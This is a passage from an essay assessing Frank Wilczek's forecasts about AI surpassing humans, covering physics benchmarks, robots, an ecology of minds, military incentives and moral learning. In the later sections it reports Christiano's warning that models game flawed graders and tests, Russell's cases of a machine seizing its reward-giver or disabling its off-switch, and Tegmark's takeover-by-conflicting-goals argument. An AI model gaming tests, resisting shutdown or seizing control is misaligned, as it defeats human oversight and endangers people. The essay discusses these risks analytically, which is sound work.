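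Other results needed less human skill. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents (language models equipped with tools) have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

Chandra and colleagues focused mainly on theoretical physics, Wilczek's own subject. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. In one example, an agent must find a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, adapt it to four dimensions, and solve the resulting equations numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

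OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the problems correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without internet access, it and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both scored 92%. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations, even in specialised fields. Some of the experts had used AI while working out their own solutions, so the agents may have had some prior exposure to the material. Even so, the agents used conventional hardware to do the kind of work Wilczek did as a graduate student, when he spent weeks on the messy algebra of the strong force.

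But the problems do not require much originality. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. Calculation comes late in the scientific process, after someone has built a theory, chosen a good question about it and turned it into a calculation. AI agents working on their own have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

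Some physicists have nevertheless begun to expect machines to overtake human minds much sooner than Wilczek did. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that humans have perhaps 30 years left to steer research in fundamental physics before AI takes over, and maybe significantly fewer. Its author admits they did not foresee that AI could contribute as early as 2025. Thirty years would fit Wilczek's "decades", but only barely his "many decades".

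Wilczek's dates have not been proved wrong, because the crossover he described concerns intelligence in general. But the reason he gave for them now looks weaker. Machines have reached or passed expert level in some of the most demanding intellectual work without self-reproducing parts or brain-like wiring. If ordinary hardware is enough for that, the difficulty of growing an artificial brain is no longer a good reason to expect humans to stay ahead in mathematics or physics for several more decades.

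### Housework and other physical skills

As a more practical test, Wilczek also considered versatile housekeeping robots and mechanical soldiers. He wrote that they would find "ready, lucrative markets", but that no machine yet had the general intelligence they would need. He thought it was proving surprisingly hard to build machines that could see, walk and handle things as well as people, who do so with little conscious effort.

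The same difficulty came up at the 2019 meeting, where the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that self-driving cars were already ten times better than human drivers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called this "way off base" and said that carmakers had completely changed their predictions in the previous three months. Wilczek took the exchange as a warning against trying to solve complicated problems without practical experience. Brooks expected more robots in homes over the next ten to twenty years, largely to care for the elderly, so even the early end of his range is 2029.

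Robots do well in factories, where engineers can arrange the parts and surroundings to suit them. People still don't commonly buy robots that can walk into any home and cook, clean and tidy up, although the market for them is as attractive as it was in 2019. The results in mathematics and physics are not evidence about household robots, because none of them required a machine to handle physical objects.

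Wilczek's remarks about experience explain the gap better than his argument about hardware. He told the meeting that AI most lacked the ability to learn from the world. In mathematics, a program can learn from a proof checker instead. The checker marks each attempt right or wrong, so the program can fail many times with little harm. A robot that fails in a kitchen can break dishes, and the next kitchen has a different layout. Mathematicians have also written down most of what they know, but people can't explain how they catch a slipping plate.

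If lack of experience is the main obstacle, robots may need enough practice, in simulation or in real homes, rather than self-reproducing parts. Engineers could provide that practice much sooner than they could build an artificial brain that grows from a single cell. Wilczek's caution about physical skill has held so far, but it gives little support to a forecast of many decades.

### Curiosity and the invention of chess

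In his interview with Charitos, Wilczek complained that ChatGPT doesn't detect its own mistakes or generate its own questions, but he didn't consider either limit fundamental. The interview is undated but must have taken place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A result from the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi partly supports the first complaint. In 2014 Parisi and other physicists were studying jamming, the change that makes a mass of loose grains rigid without forming a crystal. Two numbers in their model always added up to 1, and nobody could prove why. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* describes how Parisi and a colleague, Francesco Zamponi, solved the problem with Claude's help. Levi (2026), writing for the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, adds that Claude's idea was essentially right but its proof contained errors. The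 physicists needed dozens of rounds of correction and checking to fix the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows a way around this weakness. Lean rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to find errors. An AI system still needs something to point out its mistakes, but in mathematics that no longer has to be a person. Wilczek's complaint applies more strongly in fields without such a checker.

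His second complaint, about curiosity, has held up better. Harvard University (2026) reports that an internal version of ChatGPT solved a problem in theoretical physics that Andrew Strominger, a physicist there, wasn't sure he could solve without unlimited time. But Strominger had carefully chosen a problem that a group of collaborators had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. The designers of First Proof, a test of unpublished research problems in mathematics, draw attention to the same division of labour. As Anthropic (2026) summarises their point, most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

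Wilczek's proposed milestone, an AI that invents chess, tests this ability. He thought it would mark a move from artificial intelligence towards "artificial wisdom", and he saw faint hints of it in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Taken literally, the milestone may be too easy. In 2007 a program called Ludi, written by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, combined and tested rules for board games, and one of its inventions, Yavalath, later went on sale. But Browne had set the program the task of finding games and told it what makes a game good. A stricter milestone would require a machine to judge for itself that a new game was worth having. Strominger's choice of problem suggests that people still make that kind of judgment, at least in physics.

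Wilczek has long believed that machines will learn what questions to ask. When Brockman asked him in 2019 whether an AI could know this, he answered "Definitely, yes". He gave Charitos no date for it, and he does not appear to have published a revised forecast between 2023 and 2026. His latest known estimate is therefore still "decades, if not centuries", which he made more than three years before ChatGPT existed.

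## What does Wilczek hope for and fear from minds that surpass ours?

Wilczek expects several generations of what he calls an ecology of intelligence, in which ordinary people, people with built-in technology and many kinds of AI live side by side and change one another. Most of his hopes depend on this period, as does his explanation of how machines could become moral. His greatest fear concerns autonomous weapons and the goals their makers will train them to pursue.

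### The ecology of intelligence

In *The Unity of Intelligence*, Wilczek treats the future of minds as a continuation of people's long use of clothes, glasses and watches to make up for what their bodies lack. Smartphones extend this practice to thinking by giving their owners quick access to a vast shared memory. Wilczek's own work with ChatGPT is a modest example. He told Charitos that it makes writing less lonely, improves his memory and makes him feel smarter.

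At the 2019 meeting, Wilczek predicted that people and devices would become more intimately connected. He said that children who grow up with such devices would be "cyborgs from the very beginning" and would think differently from today's adults. He was using "cyborg" loosely, since the word usually means a being that is part organism and part machine.

He also explained why intelligence would keep increasing. Consumers want an edge over other people, better helpers and advantages for their children, and armies want better machines. Space exploration is another motive, because human bodies need plenty of water and complex food, tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and are damaged by radiation. Cyborgs or autonomous AIs could explore space much more effectively. Wilczek therefore expects "cyborgs and superminds" to lead evolution, "rather than lightly adorned Homo sapiens".

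The word "ecology" suits the variety Wilczek has in mind. He dislikes talk of AI as one thing, because a robot servant, a robot soldier and an intelligence spread across a network would have very different minds. But natural ecologies also contain predators, and more capable newcomers sometimes drive out the residents. Wilczek doesn't explain what would protect the less capable members of his ecology.

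Rodney Brooks told the meeting that he had never persuaded his students or employees to build a three-armed robot, because they found it "too icky". Wilczek thought much of people's unease about strange machines comes from not knowing what to expect, and that they might easily accept the machines once they do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik added that, according to new studies, children don't share adults' discomfort with machines that look almost human. That fits Wilczek's expectation that each generation will find the mixture more normal.

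### Archaeopteryx and the question of a successor

Wilczek ends his essay by quoting *Odd John*, a 1935 novel by the British writer Olaf Stapledon. In Wilczek's account, the hero John, a mutant with superhuman intelligence, fondly calls Homo sapiens "the Archaeopteryx of the spirit" while talking to a normal human friend. Archaeopteryx was an early feathered animal with wings, teeth and a lizard-like tail, and it probably flew badly. Wilczek adds that it was "a noble creature, and a bridge to greater ones".

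Wilczek had used the comparison before, in *Archaeopteryx Looks Up*, a 2006 magazine essay on human evolution, where he called present-day humanity "a transitional stage". He expected parents to start selecting their children's genes, and future people to be healthier, cleverer and perhaps "effectively immortal". But he thought biology had limits, and he expected "our evolutionary successors" to explore space for us. These would be either people so heavily modified that they formed another species or, more likely, new species that people had designed from scratch.

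Wilczek is clearly optimistic about greater minds, but it is less clear whether he is content for them to replace people. He compares humans to Archaeopteryx, which is extinct. But some of his greater minds would be people who had altered themselves step by step, or their descendants, and in that case humanity would have changed rather than disappeared. An AI that engineers build from scratch offers no such continuity. He also called it fortunate that the crossover would take decades or longer, which suggests he isn't eager to hand over to machines. He doesn't say what happens to unmodified people after the generations of coexistence.

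Coexistence fails in Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935). John founds a colony of superior beings on an island in the South Seas, and six great powers send warships to seize him. He and all his followers die. The colonists are not innocent, though. Transatlantis' *Mutants, Supermen, New Soviet Men, and Homo Superior* quotes a passage in which John defends killing people his group had rescued, because they endangered the colony. He tells the narrator that "if we could wipe out your whole species, frankly, we would".

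"Fondly" is therefore a generous reading. According to Stapledon's narrator, John felt both contempt and affection for individual humans, but he "heartily despised" the species, and the Archaeopteryx remark is about the species. The review *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* suggests that Stapledon wanted to shock readers with how inhuman the next stage of evolution might be. Wilczek borrowed an image and is not bound by the plot, but his essay leaves open a question that the plot raises, which is whether a mind greater than ours would see much reason to keep us.

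In 2006 Wilczek considered how different the motives of such minds could be. Natural selection gave people drives to fend off threats, find mates and care for their young. He suggested that a designed mind might instead look for the state that scores best by some mathematical measure, and then relive the same moments of bliss for ever. He was speculating about why astronomers see no alien civilisations, and thought the most advanced minds might be silent and absorbed in themselves. Stuart Russell describes a related but more dangerous problem in his essay in *Possible Minds*. If a machine seeks only the rewards that a human gives it, its best plan is to take control of the human and force them to keep giving rewards.

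In the CERN interview Wilczek was more hopeful about what machines might value. He told Charitos that synthetic minds may be drawn to beauty as a guide to truth, as physicists are. He calls a physical law beautiful when it is symmetric and productive. A symmetric thing stays the same when it is transformed, as a circle does when it turns, and a productive law yields more than the physicist put in. Asked whether machines would appreciate such beauty, he answered, "If we teach them to, yes."

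A machine that does physics has a practical reason to look for symmetry, because symmetric theories have so often turned out to be right. But it could look for symmetry without enjoying it, and even a taste for elegant equations would not make it considerate towards people. Wilczek's remark makes it easier to imagine that machines could be fellow scientists than that they would treat us well.

### Incentives and military machines

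In "They are Us", one of three observations in his 2015 answer to Edge, Wilczek wrote that AI is made by a particular human culture and reflects its values, rather than coming from an alien invasion. Less than a year earlier he had signed the article that compared superintelligence to arriving aliens, but that comparison was about the need to prepare, while this one is about where machines get their values. His observation is only partly reassuring, because the culture that builds AI may not share everyone's values, and human cultures prize victory and profit as well as kindness.

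His third observation comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in the 1730s that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". By passions Hume meant roughly all motives that don't come from reasoning. A general can work out by reasoning how to capture a city, but not whether to want it. Wilczek applies this to machines: "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior."

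This explains why a powerful machine might do harm, which the 2014 article did not. It also counts against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself how to be good. Russell argues similarly that nobody could discover by examining a chessboard and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set is also used for suicide chess, where players try to lose their pieces.

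Wilczek thought incentives were most likely to go wrong in military AI. An army wants its machines to be alert to threats and skilled at defeating them. If those qualities go "even slightly awry", he wrote, they become paranoia and aggression, and researchers could discover that they had made possible "armies of powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs".

He doesn't spell out how the slide would happen, but a simple calculation makes it believable. Suppose designers judge missing a real attack to be 1,000 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. A machine that minimises expected harm will then respond whenever it puts the probability of an attack above 1 in 1,001. At that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 responses are mistakes. A rival's machine with the same rule may take one of those responses for an attack and answer it, even though neither machine has malfunctioned.

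Competition between militaries makes this danger harder to avoid. Wilczek pointed out that militaries have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel compelled to compete with one another. He added wryly that they too "anticipate possible threats and prepare to combat them", the disposition he feared in their machines. Commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that might start a war by itself or fire on its own side. But if a rival's weapons act in milliseconds, an army that waits for human approval may fear losing.

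Wilczek hoped that researchers would use "careful restraint and tact". A dispute between Anthropic and the US government suggests that AI developers may have limited power to exercise such restraint. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

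The dispute shows a military resisting the kind of restraint Wilczek asked for. It is not evidence that any weapon has become paranoid, and many people would rather have governments than companies decide how armies fight.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. In November 2026 he warned that ordinary training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in how they are graded. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a test can earn the reward by exploiting a weakness in the test.

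Christiano's argument supports Wilczek's claim that incentives drive behaviour, but it doesn't depend on there being an army or an enemy. Wilczek acknowledged that incentives "might go wrong in many ways", and if Christiano is right, they are already going wrong in one of those ways in civilian AI.

### Learning to be moral

At the 2019 meeting, Wilczek called the idea that anyone can program morality "very misguided". People walk, learn languages and see in three dimensions without knowing how, and they learned these skills largely by interacting with the world. They understand even less about what morality is or how they learn it. Machines would therefore have to learn morality as people do, through experience with the world and with others, and decades of coexistence would give them the opportunity.

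People would have to learn too. When Seth Lloyd suggested practising being nice to AIs "before we let them appoint our president", Wilczek agreed and recommended humility. He also rejected talk of "us versus them", saying that AIs are human creations and will interact closely with people and be part of society.

In the same book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people should build "tools, not colleagues". Dennett once challenged his students to describe a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Such a robot would be hard to penalize for breaking the contract. Prison would hardly trouble a machine, and dismantling one doesn't kill it if someone has kept a copy of its software. People learn to behave partly because they are vulnerable and depend on others. Wilczek sees an advantage in machines that don't tire, age or die, but such machines also lack some of the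 pressure that makes people moral. Designers could give a machine something to lose, though Dennett warns that they could also choose not to.

Wilczek's own use of Hume creates a further difficulty, because knowing what morality requires is different from caring about it. A confidence trickster understands what other people value and uses that knowledge to rob them. If incentives drive behaviour, a machine that lives among people will learn to be good only if it has some incentive to be good, not just to seem good. The models that worry Christiano also learn from experience, but they learn how to get a high score.

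### Time and second chances

The main objection to Wilczek's approach is that it works only if the transition is slow and people can survive the mistakes. The makers of a household robot that behaves badly can correct it and try again, but there might be no second attempt with a superintelligence. In his essay in *Possible Minds*, Tegmark prefers the methods of safety engineering, which NASA used before the Moon landings. It worked through everything that could go wrong, because nobody could help the astronauts once they had left. Tegmark wants researchers to find out how to make AI "understand, adopt, and retain our goals" before it reaches the human level.

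Tegmark reasons that the outcome of a conflict of goals depends on power. While machines are weak, a badly chosen goal causes trouble but people still prevail. A superintelligence would be better than people at achieving its goals, so its goals would prevail. This could happen even if it were not hostile, let alone one of Wilczek's vicious paranoiacs, just as people flood anthills to build hydroelectric dams without hating ants. In the survey Tegmark quotes, experts gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. That would leave little time to correct gaps in what the machines had learned while they were weaker.

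Russell is closer to Wilczek, because he also doubts that anyone can write down human purposes correctly. He warns of this with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine told to make the oceans less acidic might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere in the process. But Russell wants to design machines that aim to satisfy human preferences and start out uncertain what those preferences are, rather than rely on coexistence to teach machines what people want.

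He illustrates this with a game. Harriet values a paper clip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, but her robot, Robby, doesn't know this. Harriet first makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each while Robby watches. Robby then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet makes two staples, Robby concludes that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robby makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 50. The game therefore gives Harriet a reason to teach Robby her preferences and gives him a reason to learn them.

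The same uncertainty gives Robby a reason to leave the off-switch alone, since Harriet would press it only to prevent something she didn't want. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell's proposal thus supplies the incentive missing from Wilczek's account of moral learning, but it is still far from a finished solution. People are inconsistent and disagree with one another, and some enjoy the suffering of others. In an answer published by Edge, Russell added that nobody yet knows to what extent small errors in a machine's values become more dangerous as the machine gets better at making decisions.

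In 2019 Wilczek assumed there would be time for all this. Some people who work on AI now think that governments and companies will have to make that time. Democracy Now! reported in July 2026 that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even that delay would give people and machines only 14 years to learn from each other, rather than the several generations Wilczek was counting on.
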